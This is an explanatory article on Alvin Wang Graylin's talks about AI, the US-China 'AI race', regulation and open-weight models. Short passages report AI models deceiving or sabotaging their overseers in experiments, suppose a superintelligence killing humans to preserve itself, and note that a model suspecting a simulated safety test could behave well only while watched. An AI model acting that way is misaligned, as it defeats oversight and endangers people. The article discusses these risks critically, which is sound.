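# Alvin Wang Graylin's talks and interviews on AI and US-China relations

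## Who Alvin Wang Graylin is and the race he argues about

Alvin Wang Graylin is an American technologist and former HTC executive who argues that the United States and China should stop treating artificial intelligence as a race and should build parts of it together. He makes this case mostly in talks, podcasts and interviews. In 2023 he spoke largely to virtual-reality developers, but by 2026 he was explaining AI policy to a foreign-policy audience. He opposes the view, widely supported in Washington and among American AI companies, that the first country to build sufficiently capable AI will be able to dominate every other, and that the United States therefore must not slow down.

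### Career

Graylin was born in China during the Cultural Revolution and moved to the United States at nine. His American grandmother had reported on the Sino-Japanese War. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Alvin W. Graylin*, a profile page, lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the University of Washington and two master's degrees from MIT, one in electrical engineering and computer science and one in business. In Voices of VR's *HTC's Enterprise VR Strategy + Debate about the Future of AI*, a podcast interview from March 2023, he said he studied neural networks, language processing and computer architecture at Washington. At MIT he studied symbolic AI, the older approach of programming explicit rules and logic. He says he first worked in virtual reality around 1993, with the pioneer Tom Furness.

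Graylin's work for Intel took him to China. Intel opened its first Beijing office in 1985, according to a chronology on the Chinese technology site ZOL, *英特尔中国大事记(1985年至2007年)* (2007), and celebrated its twentieth anniversary in China in June 2005 (Intel, 2005). Manoush Zomorodi, who hosts the public-radio programme TED Radio Hour, mistakenly said in *Who is really shaping the future of AI?* (2025) that Graylin helped Intel open its first office in China in 1994. Intel did open its first development laboratory there that year, and a second Intel press release gives the same year for its first software labs in the country. Graylin's own account on the programme fits this record better. He recalled taking a 20-page plan for a consumer PC market to Intel's general manager for China, so Intel already had a business there. A PC then cost $2,000 to $3,000, and he estimated the average Chinese income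 at $200 to $300 a year.

His first notable Chinese company was mInfo, founded in 2005, which answered questions sent by text message. Users could phrase a query however they liked, in English or in pinyin (Chinese written in Roman letters), and received a sentence in reply. Beijing's Olympic organisers chose it as the search provider for the official mobile site of the 2008 Games, according to Sports Video Group's *Beijing Olympic Committee Selects mInfo as Mobile Search Provider* (2008). Graylin told Voices of VR that all three Chinese phone carriers also used the technology for customer service and, by his figures, cut their telephone staff by 30 to 40 percent. He likened the service to ChatGPT, which is a fair comparison for what users saw, though no large language model existed in 2005.

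He went on to other start-ups and senior jobs at cybersecurity firms, then joined HTC, the Taiwanese maker of phones and virtual-reality headsets. AWE's *Alvin Wang Graylin*, his speaker page for the Augmented World Expo, an industry conference, dates his presidency of HTC China to 2016–2023. He also invested on HTC's behalf in more than 100 firms, by his count, working on extended reality (XR), which covers virtual and augmented reality. He then moved back to Seattle after almost twenty years in China and turned to policy. Lawfare's *Alvin Wang Graylin* lists his current posts as a professorship in AI and technology policy at the University of Washington, a digital fellowship at Stanford, and a senior fellowship at the Asia Society's centre for the study of China. He also co-wrote *Our Next Reality* (2024), a book on AI and the metaverse.

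This background is strong for some of the subjects he discusses and thinner for others. He has designed hardware, sold products to Chinese consumers and carriers, and seen American restrictions take effect from inside China. None of his listed posts was at a laboratory that trains the most advanced AI models or in a government negotiating with another. His career selling technology in both the United States and China also gave him a long commercial interest in good relations between them. Listeners may reasonably keep that interest in mind without holding it against his argument.

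### The claim about GPUs

On TED Radio Hour, Graylin said that a project he worked on for Intel in 1993 became "the technology that all GPUs are based on today". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that train and run most modern AI, so the claim bears directly on his authority about AI hardware and would make him a contributor to the foundation of the field. He did not name the project, but in March 2023 he told Voices of VR that he had worked at Intel on MMX, a set of multimedia instructions for the CPU, a computer's main processor. He placed that work "before the GPUs were being used". The two accounts very probably concern the same job.

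MMX was a set of 57 instructions that Intel added to its ordinary PC processors. *Intel's MMX Speeds Multimedia* (Gwennap, 1996) explained the design when Intel announced it. While a conventional instruction adds one pair of numbers, an MMX instruction treats a 64-bit storage slot as a row of smaller numbers (eight of 8 bits, four of 16 or two of 32) and adds it to another row in one step. This is called SIMD, for single instruction, multiple data. It suits pictures and sound because the colour of a pixel or a sample of audio fits into a small number. Gwennap expected multimedia programs to run 50 to 100 percent faster. He also noted that Motorola, Hewlett-Packard and Sun already had chips with similar instructions, and the principle goes back to supercomputers of the early 1970s.

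*NVIDIA Tesla* (2008), by Lindholm, Nickolls, Oberman and colleagues, who designed GPUs at Nvidia, traces GPUs to graphics pipelines, which were chains of circuits that each did one fixed job in drawing a three-dimensional scene. It dates the first GPU to 1999. Part of that GPU moved and lit the corners of the triangles that make up a scene, using 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions and very large or small values. MMX could not have done that job because it worked on whole numbers and could not multiply 32-bit values. Gwennap singled out 3D geometry as a task that would gain little from MMX for that reason.

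Graphics circuits started becoming programmable in 2001, and in 2006 Nvidia merged the separate types into one general processor that could also run scientific programs. Lindholm and colleagues describe how that processor issues each instruction to a group of 32 threads, which are small programs that run side by side and can each branch independently. They say this design is related to SIMD, in which an instruction operates on a fixed row of data and the programmer has to arrange the data to fit the row. On the GPU, the programmer writes for a single thread and the hardware does the grouping.

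Graylin's claim has some basis. Peddie, in *SIMD started it, SIMT improved it*, writes that the GPUs of around 1999 used simple SIMD designs, so MMX and the early GPU share a principle. But that principle predates both, and sharing it doesn't make one the basis of the other. Graylin's 2023 account, in which he worked on an early multimedia architecture for the CPU, holds up, but the 2025 version does not. Nothing about China or AI policy depends on this. But Graylin argues largely through figures and anecdotes from memory, and his account of a real and respectable piece of engineering became considerably exaggerated, so his other factual claims need checking one at a time.

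### The argument for racing

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Graylin summarizes the view he rejects. His summary starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people are paid for. His usual benchmark for AGI is the average person in a white-collar job. The Cipher Brief's contributor page, *Alvin W. Graylin*, has a similar definition, "the ability to replace human cognitive labor".

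Once a country has AGI, it can use the system to improve AI itself. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each version of AI helps to build a better one. Progress no longer depends on how fast human programmers work, and each improvement makes the next come sooner. Graylin's benchmark for AGI, a machine that matches the average office worker, is a little too low for this argument. Such a machine is not obviously able to do the work of a leading AI researcher, and the case for a rapid take-off requires one that can, or at least a quick way to build it.

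The process is supposed to end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Its owner would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI large enough to dominate every rival. In the version Graylin recounts, such a system could break into any bank, shut down any power grid and read any encrypted message. A rival six months behind would face a system that had improved many times over in that time, and the gap would widen every day. The argument therefore treats a short lead as permanent, unlike with most technologies, where the runner-up catches up and sells a cheaper version.

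The last step of the argument concerns China. If its government wants the same prize and will not stop, an American slowdown would let China win. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that both countries would be safer if both went slowly. The United States would still have reason to press on, either to secure the lead if China slowed down or to avoid losing if it did not, and planners in Beijing can reason the same way about Washington. Graylin reports hearing Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, say in an interview roughly that they would like to slow down but China would not. Even someone who sees only a modest chance of a decisive advantage may still think that the risk of permanent domination by a rival justifies almost any expense.

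Supporters of the AI race do say much of what their opponents attribute to them. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. RealClearWorld's *The Real AI Race* (2025) collects similar language from the administration, including an early executive order on America's "global AI dominance". In July 2025, the White House published an AI action plan titled "Winning the AI Race". According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the plan's premise was that the dominant country would gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages.

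These official phrases don't mention self-improving machines, and one argument for staying ahead doesn't depend on them. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that a major concern was China coming to dominate the "global AI stack", the layers of chips, models and software on which other countries would build. Chinese models would then carry the Communist Party's values into everyday use around the world. That worry makes sense even if AI improves gradually and nobody gains a decisive advantage. Graylin disputes most of the take-off story, above all the belief that Beijing is racing towards the same goal, but disproving that story would not answer Kahl's concern.

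The racing argument leads to two practical disputes that recur throughout Graylin's appearances. One is over export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, so denying a rival the best chips should slow it down. On TED Radio Hour, the NPR correspondent John Ruwitch compared selling such chips to China with Manhattan Project scientists handing over their blueprints. The need to win the race can also be a reason to sell chips, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited it when he defended exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

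The other dispute concerns open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Graylin usually calls them "open source". Several leading Chinese companies release their models this way, while the best-known American companies mostly keep theirs private. If a small lead in AI is decisive, publishing a strong model gives that lead away, but if AI is more like electricity, publishing one is a way to attract users and contributors.

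The same logic works against safety rules, since any delay to a launch means losing ground. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts the race story with a rival one, in which AI is dangerous enough to call for slower development and collective action between countries. It describes an odd situation in which many of the most powerful people in AI want to believe both. The prisoner's dilemma partly explains this, because a person can think the technology dangerous and still prefer to be the one who builds it first. The question underlying most of Graylin's public remarks is whether two governments can get out of the dilemma.

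### The appearances

His subjects changed a good deal in three years. At the early events, during his HTC career, China came up mainly as a market. By 2025 his main theme was the US-China rivalry, which he discussed at a Stanford seminar and then in a TED conversation with Zomorodi, *3 possible futures for AI*.

| Date | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2023 | Voices of VR, recorded at the SXSW festival in Austin | HTC's virtual-reality business, then a debate with the host, Kent Bye, about the future of AI |
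| 31 May 2023 | AWE, main-stage panel | Where AI and the metaverse meet |
| 2 June 2023 | AWE, fireside chat | Spatial computing and the Virtual World Society, a non-profit he later chaired |
| 2024 | Book tour for *Our Next Reality* | AI and XR |
| 21 April 2025 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, seminar | "The Realities of the U.S.-China AI Arms Race" |
| 2025 | TED, Graylin and Zomorodi | Three possible futures for AI |
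| 19 December 2025 | TED Radio Hour | Who is shaping AI, and whether the arms race is real |
| Summer 2026 | Council on Foreign Relations, *The President's Inbox* | The race, Chinese regulation, chip controls and cooperation on safety |

Much of this record is machine-made transcripts, and for some talks only an abstract survives, which gives his topic but not his reasoning. The transcripts are good enough to follow an argument but unreliable for names and numbers. The TED Radio Hour transcript has more than one spelling of the host's surname. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that its transcript was produced by software and may contain errors. In one passage, the cost of running AI falls by "$10 to $40 per year", where Graylin almost certainly said ten to forty times. A strange figure in one of these texts may therefore be a transcription error, but the sentence about GPUs is too clear,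 and too close to what he had told Voices of VR, to be one.

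## 2023 and 2024: debates about AI risk and the book tour

Before he publicly disputed US policy on China, Graylin debated Kent Bye, the host of Voices of VR, about whether highly capable AI was coming and whether it was desirable. They recorded their first debate at SXSW on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. When Bye asked his usual closing question, about the ultimate potential of virtual reality, Graylin talked mostly about AI and work.

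### The SXSW debate

Graylin told Voices of VR that AI would replace junior office and creative workers before manual workers. Within ten years, he said, one senior lawyer might do the work of a team, and a software project that once needed 100 or 200 people might need five or ten. He expected the extra output to pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. People would then look for fulfilment in virtual worlds, where "everybody can have a realm to govern over".

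Bye doubted the technology. ChatGPT had written a plausible but partly invented biography of him, which he took as a sign that language models string together probable words without understanding them. He also objected that, even if the models improved, companies would have used people's work without consent to build systems that then took their jobs, and the profits would go to a few firms. He added that people had often predicted that new machines would bring a life of leisure, and it had never arrived. He thought that who gains from a machine depends more on economic and political arrangements than on the machine itself.

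Graylin answered that earlier machines replaced muscle, while AI replaces thought, the one thing at which humans are exceptional. He pointed out that even a squirrel can outrun a person. This is a reasonable argument for why employment might fall this time, but it doesn't address Bye's point about distribution, because a basic income needs a government able and willing to tax the winners, and Graylin largely assumed there would be one.

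He was cautious about dates. He said that 70 or 80 percent of experts expected AGI within 30 or 40 years. It could then develop itself, and superintelligence might follow in anything from days to decades, though he thought the slower course more likely. His worst case was a dictator who happened to get there first and used the system to rule the world. He treated this as a real possibility in 2023, but he now spends much of his time rejecting the similar idea of decisive advantage. As reassurance, he pointed out that governments had brought nuclear and chemical weapons under some control.

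Graylin and Bye disagreed most sharply about the very long run. Graylin suggested that over perhaps a thousand years people might merge with digital minds or give way to them, and that such minds would be better suited to exploring the galaxy. Bye insisted that AI should serve humans. Graylin compared AI to a child who becomes cleverer and richer than its parents, and said that no decent parent would demand the child's labour in return. Bye replied that a child doesn't put thousands of people out of work. He also questioned whether a machine could be conscious, since consciousness might require a living body and no test could settle the matter. Graylin conceded that both were guessing.

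### Two kinds of risk

They met again on the main stage of AWE on 31 May 2023, joined by Tony Parisi of the blockchain company Lamina1. The investor Amy LaMeyer moderated. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LaMeyer asked the panel what they thought of it.

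In Bye's published transcript, *AWE Panel on the Intersection of AI and the Metaverse*, Graylin distinguished two dangers. The first was that people would misuse AI to manipulate others or set off a chain of disasters, which existing systems were already capable enough to allow. The second was that a superintelligence would kill humans because it judged them harmful or sought to preserve itself. He considered misuse the greater danger because he had seen no significant data showing that systems turn evil as they get smarter. He still thought the statement had merit, mainly because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, had signed it. He said people should be conscious of the risk but did not need to panic.

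A minute earlier, Graylin had pointed out that modern models learn for themselves from human-made material, and that humans treat each other and animals badly. He said he "would be very worried" if AI took after humans. That is a reason to fear the system itself, whoever is using it, and he never fully reconciled it with his low estimate of the second danger.

Bye objected that talk of superintelligence makes AI into a god, exaggerates what it can do and so works as advertising. Meanwhile, facial recognition was misidentifying Black people, some of whom were jailed as a result, and technology companies were dismissing the ethicists who might have objected. He preferred the European Union's approach, which bans the most dangerous uses and sets lighter requirements for the rest. Graylin shared his distrust of the companies. He saw the largest ones' repeated warnings of danger and offers to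 help write the rules as an attempt to shut out smaller laboratories. He also said that a company setting its own rules was "a formula for something bad to happen".

In the spring of 2023, he described a race between AI companies. When Google releases a product, he said, OpenAI has to respond faster, and everyone runs for a finish line "which we don't know if it's a good finish line". He proposed making the developers of models legally responsible for what goes wrong. He later extended the argument about a race to the US and Chinese governments.

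The panel also returned to what language models could do. Bye relied on the argument of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that their errors must accumulate. A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 percent, a 100-token answer would be right only about 37 percent of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one, whereas models that check and revise their own work do recover. Progress since then has favoured Graylin on this question. But he also overstated his case when he said that training on small, specialised data sets eliminated essentially all invented facts. Such training can reduce the problem, but leading models still make things up.

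Graylin wanted to discuss a model's abilities separately from the question of who owned its training data. Bye thought that separating them would delay dealing with the harm until nobody could undo it. They were partly addressing different questions. A model trained on stolen books may be as capable as one trained on licensed books, but its capability doesn't determine whether its maker should have been allowed to release it.

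### Chinese, European and American rules

When LaMeyer asked about China, Graylin praised Chinese rules that he said had come out about a month earlier. AI-generated material had to carry a watermark, providers had to account for their sources and correct faults within a fixed time, and users could face consequences for misuse. He thought the United States could follow the example.

The rules he described were still a draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had published for comment on 11 April 2023. The final measures, which took effect on 15 August, were looser. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content, but the final text dropped the deadline. The draft also required output to be true and accurate, while the final text required providers only to take steps to improve accuracy. Both versions required providers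 to uphold "core socialist values", which Graylin did not mention on stage.

Three years later he made larger claims, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that China regulates AI more than Europe does, that the regulator had checked 700 or 800 models before their release, and that Chinese laboratories are liable for the harm they cause. This time he mentioned that the checks cover "their propaganda, their messaging". The official testing standard of 2024 puts political content first, ahead of discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. The checks deal mostly with what a chatbot tells the public, and much less with the help it might give a hacker or a terrorist, the danger Graylin ranks highest. He also suggested that the checks apply to every model, but the 2023 measures exempt companies and researchers who don't offer a service to the public.

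The comparison with Europe depends on what one counts. China acted earlier on consumer products and requires approval before launch. The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of uses, including hiring, credit and policing, but much of it does not yet apply. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed in August. Graylin was right that other important parts had been delayed. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for the rules on high-risk systems.

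His point about liability has some support. The Chinese measures make a provider responsible for generated content as its producer, and in February 2024 a court in Guangzhou ordered an AI service to pay damages for images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. But that was an ordinary copyright dispute, and it fell far short of a general duty to compensate society. Graylin said that no one had been punished in the American cases in which people killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The lawsuits have had some effect, though. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claim against the company Character.AI go forward, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others. Settlements give companies a reason to be careful, which is what Graylin wants liability to do, even though they aren't punishments.

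He also thought that American policy had become stricter than it looked. He said a recent executive order was officially voluntary, but within days the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline because of the cybersecurity threat, and OpenAI soon had to seek approval for each customer of a new model. He complained that these measures covered only security and left out deepfakes, addiction among children, biased algorithms and liability.

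Graylin cites the Chinese rules to answer executives who say they can't slow down because China won't, but this is only a partial answer. He says himself that regulation "hasn't slowed them down that much", so the rules can hardly show that Beijing is willing to accept a slower pace. They do suggest that a country can label deepfakes and test chatbots without dropping out of the competition. This is a useful point against those who oppose any regulation, but someone worried about a sprint to superintelligence could accept it and still be worried.

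Graylin tends to describe Chinese controls favourably. At SXSW he said that China doesn't really ban Google and Facebook, which simply choose not to follow local rules on data and censorship. Google closed its mainland search engine in 2010 because it would no longer censor results, but the state also blocks both companies' sites. In 2024 he played down the social credit system, describing it as a blacklist for people, mostly in business, who default on loans. He was right that no nationwide score for everyday behaviour exists, though some cities tried local versions.

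### *Our Next Reality*

Graylin wrote the book with Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who built an early mixed-reality system for the US Air Force. It is structured as a debate, with Graylin arguing the hopeful side and Rosenberg the wary one. Both expect the internet to become a three-dimensional "metaverse" that people enter through headsets and later through ordinary-looking glasses. AI would make this affordable by generating the virtual worlds. Graylin blames a shortage of these worlds for slow headset sales. The metaverse, in turn, would give people something to do once AI had taken their jobs. Graylin told WorkInFintech, a careers podcast that recorded him at SXSW in 2024, that the two technologies would solve each other's problems.

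In the later chapters, which are much more speculative, Graylin imagines a superintelligence that plans the economy and perhaps governs, like a better-informed version of Plato's philosopher king. When Bye interviewed both authors in February 2024 for Voices of VR's *“Our Next Reality” Book Debates Future of XR + AI*, Graylin said he would trust an AI leader over either of that year's presidential candidates, though he would settle for an AI adviser. He also thought it a mistake to align AI too closely with present human values, given that earlier generations had accepted slavery.

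Graylin's optimism rests on his belief that understanding brings compassion. He worried less about a superintelligence than about the early AGI that would precede it, which he compared to the uneducated young people whom bad leaders recruit. Rosenberg called the idea of controlling a superintelligence "wishful thinking". He gave the example of a machine that strips away the atmosphere because its solar panels would work better without one. The machine would not hate humans, just as humans seldom hate the species they wipe out. Graylin objected that such a machine would have fusion power and no need of solar panels, which answers the example but not the broader point that a machine could destroy humans without hating them. His stronger reply was that much depends on the goal the machine's makers set. A system built to understand the universe might value humans as a source of information, while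 one built to grow as fast as possible might not.

But that reply concedes a lot. If the outcome depends on the goal, intelligence alone doesn't make a machine kind, and the lack of evidence that smarter systems become evil is less comforting than Graylin made it sound, because the danger Rosenberg described requires only indifference.

Rosenberg also feared nearer-term risks, such as a friendly, lifelike AI salesperson that could draw out personal details people wouldn't type into a form, then use them to persuade. Graylin agreed, and added mass unemployment and the use of AI to make viruses or chemical weapons or to carry out cyberattacks, though he didn't expect misuse to threaten the whole species. They disagreed about the remedy. Rosenberg wanted governments to contain superintelligence as they do nuclear weapons, and hoped that groups of people linked by AI could think well enough together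 to keep humans in charge. Graylin doubted that such groups could do this, arguing that a million chess masters would still lose to a computer.

Bye mainly criticized Graylin for reasoning backwards from a utopia. Replacing artists and clerks might be harmless if they had a generous basic income, Bye argued, but companies are replacing them without one. Graylin partly accepted this and said the world would probably get darker before it got brighter. He thought AI development was moving too fast, and he now blamed a race between countries as well as companies. If any one country or company won, he said, "we all lose". He proposed a worldwide "Apollo project" to pool talent and computing power and share the result, an early version of his proposal for a CERN for AI.

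Graylin continued to call for global cooperation on AI during the book tour. In June 2024 he spent 88 minutes on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, a technology entrepreneur's podcast, and the episode's listing includes a segment called "Democratizing AI Through Global Collaboration". China Herald's *Why we need a global approach for AI* (2024) reports that he pleaded for such an approach on WISE on Air in July, when almost every country was trying to invest in its own AI. Other hosts asked about different aspects of the book, such as what it meant for artists and storytellers in Culture and Code's *Reinventing Creativity with AI and XR with Alvin Wang Graylin* (2024).

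### Forecasts and the virtual economy

Graylin's timeline for AGI shortened quickly during these two years. In March 2023 he said it was 30 or 40 years away. By February 2024 he thought it fairly likely by the end of the decade, and cited Metaculus, which he described as some 2,000 research scientists but which is a forecasting site open to anyone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in January 2024, gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task only by 2047. In ACM ByteCast (2025), an Association for Computing Machinery podcast released that January, he saw a very high probability of AGI within one to five years, with superintelligence months or years later. He advised students that it was probably too late to start a career in AI research and that they should apply AI to medicine, education or the climate.

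Graylin readily admits that he has been wrong about technology dates before. In the early 1990s he expected everyone to be using virtual reality within ten years. When he joined HTC, he privately forecast more than 100 million headsets within about five years, but the industry had reached only tens of millions of users by the time of the ByteCast interview. AI has moved far faster than headsets, so these errors don't refute his AI forecast, but they are a reason to treat his dates with caution.

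Graylin expected AI to displace office workers first and humanoid robots to displace manual and service workers later. He spoke of 10 to 40 percent of the population losing their current work and, with it, much of their sense of identity. As a solution, he proposed an economy inside the metaverse, where people anywhere could sell teaching, art, music, cultural tours or even virtual child care to customers in other countries. This would move money from rich countries to poor ones without relying on charity. *AI, AGI, and the Metaverse* (2024), an unsigned summary of the Diamandis episode, records the same hope that location would stop limiting what a capable person could earn.

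The plan's weakness is that an AI can also deliver any service a person can deliver through a headset, probably for less. The work Graylin expects to last longest depends on people dealing with people, and much of it, such as a nanny's, happens in person. A virtual economy might still support workers whose customers specifically want a human, and it could help with retraining, but it seems unlikely to absorb a third of the workforce.

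Graylin also proposed using virtual worlds to test whether AI is safe. Developers could place an early model among a billion simulated beings, run the world for a million or a billion years of virtual time, and watch whether the model became aggressive or compassionate. He thought this would answer the worry that a model might behave well only until it had power. But a longer run can't answer it alone, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation has the same reason to behave in year one million as on the first day. The simulation would also need enormous computing power. Smaller simulations can still expose faults that a model has no reason or ability to hide.

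On the same podcast, Graylin repeated that no research shows that more advanced AI is more malicious. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 have weakened that claim, because leading models sometimes deceived or sabotaged the people in charge of them to reach a goal. However, this happened mostly in contrived tests and does not show that malice rises steadily with ability.

He was more confident about misuse, drawing on his years in cybersecurity. He warned that a small team that finds a flaw first can break into a bank or shut down a power grid, while the defenders have to protect everything. He later made the certainty that such attackers exist his main argument for cooperation between Washington and Beijing. He also warned that as models become small enough to run on personal devices, nobody can monitor them for abuse as they can in a data centre. Open-weight models, which he generally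 favours, make that problem harder because their developers can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

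## 2025: three futures and the case for a shared AI laboratory

In 2025 Graylin began speaking to foreign policy audiences, and rivalry between the United States and China became his main subject. At that year's Abundance360 summit, in a session moderated by Peter Diamandis, he explained how an AI arms race would shape the next five to ten years, according to the China Speakers Bureau, an agency that represents him. On 21 April he spoke at Stanford about how the conflict had begun and how to resolve it "without accidentally destroying the planet", according to the abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Realities of the U.S.-China AI Arms Race* (2025). In May he addressed a salon of the Committee for the Republic in Washington. Chas Freeman, a retired ambassador who interpreted for Richard Nixon in Beijing in 1972, introduced him there as a rare American who knew both countries' AI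 industries (Freeman, *Artificial Intelligence in Sino-American Relations*, 2025).

Graylin joined Bye and Rosenberg on stage again on 12 June, in Voices of VR's *Socratic Debate on Future of AI XR from AWE 2025 Panel*. In August he told the podcast Hey AI that China's aims for AI were mainly economic, while the United States looked to military strategy, according to China Herald's *Comparing US and China strategies on AI* (2025).

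Graylin gave the fullest versions of his argument at the end of the year. He spoke with Manoush Zomorodi at the TEDNext conference in November. His essay "Beyond Rivalry" appeared on 11 December in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection on the economics of AI. He spoke with Zomorodi again on TED Radio Hour on 19 December.

### Three futures

Graylin names each of his futures after a film or television series. In *Elysium* (2013), the rich live on a space station and everyone else on a ruined Earth. In his version, the big AI laboratories gain so much money and influence that they effectively control the government. AI then does more and more of the work, the profits go to the owners, and society divides into a few trillionaires and everybody else, who have no way to move up. He told TED Radio Hour that this was the most likely of the three.

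In the TED conversation, Graylin and Zomorodi outlined how the Mad Max future would escalate from an AI race to an AI war, then to a "kinetic" war with conventional weapons, and potentially to a nuclear one. On the radio, he added that Taiwan was a possible trigger and that recovery might take centuries. He also described meeting influential people in Washington who wanted to reach superintelligence first and use it to send China "back to the Stone Age". When he asked whether China would let them, they answered that it would probably fight back, and that war was inevitable anyway. He did not name these people, so readers cannot verify the story.

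In the Star Trek future, countries share the technology and it brings abundance. The series has an alien species, the Vulcans, bring advanced technology to Earth. Graylin gives that part to AI, with the advantage that humans decide when it arrives and how to use it. (In the film that shows the Vulcans' arrival, they land ten years after a third world war, a detail he leaves out.)

In Graylin's account, the path the world takes depends mostly on how governments and companies think about AI. If they treat it as a weapon or a source of private wealth, they get one of the dark futures, and if they treat it as a public good, they get the bright one. This is thin as a theory of politics, but the Mad Max future has a more definite mechanism behind it. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a race for a decisive military technology can cause a war before anyone wins the race, because the country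 that falls behind may see an attack as its last chance to avoid permanent inferiority. Graylin doubts that AI will ever give anyone such a decisive advantage, but a government that wrongly believes it is about to fall behind permanently has the same motive to attack.

John Ruwitch, the NPR correspondent who followed Graylin on the programme, agreed that Taiwan was the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. But Beijing's claim to the island is decades older than the AI race and would remain if that race ended.

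Elysium has a different problem. Graylin often says that no laboratory keeps its lead for long, and that free Chinese models follow close behind the best American ones. If so, it is hard to see how a few laboratories could grow rich enough to run the country by selling access to models. The inequality he fears could still arise through ownership of data centres, chips and the businesses that replace their staff with AI. In that case, sharing the models would do little to prevent it, and taxes and competition law would matter more.

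### Who gains from the race

Graylin says that AI companies frighten the government with a foreign enemy and get contracts, subsidies and lenient rules in return, as arms manufacturers have done for nearly a century. He thinks most of them know they are really competing with each other for the fame and money that would come from inventing AGI.

Much of the lobbying record supports him. Transformer recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website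 warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded a group that ran advertisements with a similar warning. Scale AI, whose chief executive warned Congress about Chinese spending, had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

It is harder to show that the companies don't believe what they say. Transformer allows that some are sincere, and their interests conflict. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which loses sales to them, calls them misguided, and each says its own policy would beat China. The companies didn't invent Chinese competition either. A venture capitalist told Ruwitch that American firms had talked about pausing together to agree on some safety rules. Then, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, and the discussion turned to national security.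 Graylin is right that the companies exploit the rivalry, but that doesn't establish how dangerous the rivalry is.

### The two plans of July 2025

Graylin summarised the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 as building the largest data centres, powering them by any means, and then requiring America's friends to use American chips and models, so that everybody depends on the United States. Three days later China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Graylin said China was offering to build an advanced AI with the rest of the world, train it on everybody's data and release it as open source.

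The contrast in tone had consequences. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the American plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

Graylin overstates the contrast in substance, though. The American plan has a section encouraging open-source and open-weight models, which he didn't mention. The Chinese plan supports open-source communities, shared data and help for poorer countries, but it doesn't commit China to building a common model with anyone. The comparison is also a little unfair to Washington, since the American plan is a domestic programme and the Chinese one is a diplomatic document written for foreigners. China's domestic plan, AI Plus,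 aims to get AI into industry and public services, and is better evidence that Beijing has different priorities.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

He relied more on what Chinese companies do. He said that the world's five leading open models all came from Chinese laboratories, and that universities and start-ups everywhere were using them. He argued that a country bent on domination would keep its best model to itself. Zomorodi suggested that sharing the models might be a way to gain influence. Graylin agreed that this was probably part of the government's intention, and compared it to how Hollywood had promoted American values.

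In 2026 he also gave the Council on Foreign Relations a commercial reason for openness. He said a private laboratory has perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 researchers, while a company that publishes its model can draw on the two or three million people who do AI research around the world. Outsiders had made about 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, he said, some of them small enough for a laptop. He denied that Beijing had planned any of this. He said officials first rebuked DeepSeek for giving away such a good model, then changed their minds when they saw how well the world received it.

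Graylin told TED Radio Hour that the versions offered to Chinese users have some censorship, but that the ones posted for download are "unconstrained" and "just the raw models". He was wrong about the downloadable versions. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on about 300 topics censored in China, because the downloaded original avoided them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested DeepSeek's models that September and found that they repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The security firm CrowdStrike ran the raw R1 on its own machines and found that the code it wrote was up to 50 percent more likely to have serious security flaws when a request mentioned a subject such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek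 intended this, and it may be a side effect of political training. A letter to Airbnb from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites both tests.

Graylin was right that users can retrain the models, as Perplexity did. But they have to know about a bias to remove it, and few would think to test whether including the word "Tibet" in a prompt makes a model write less secure code.

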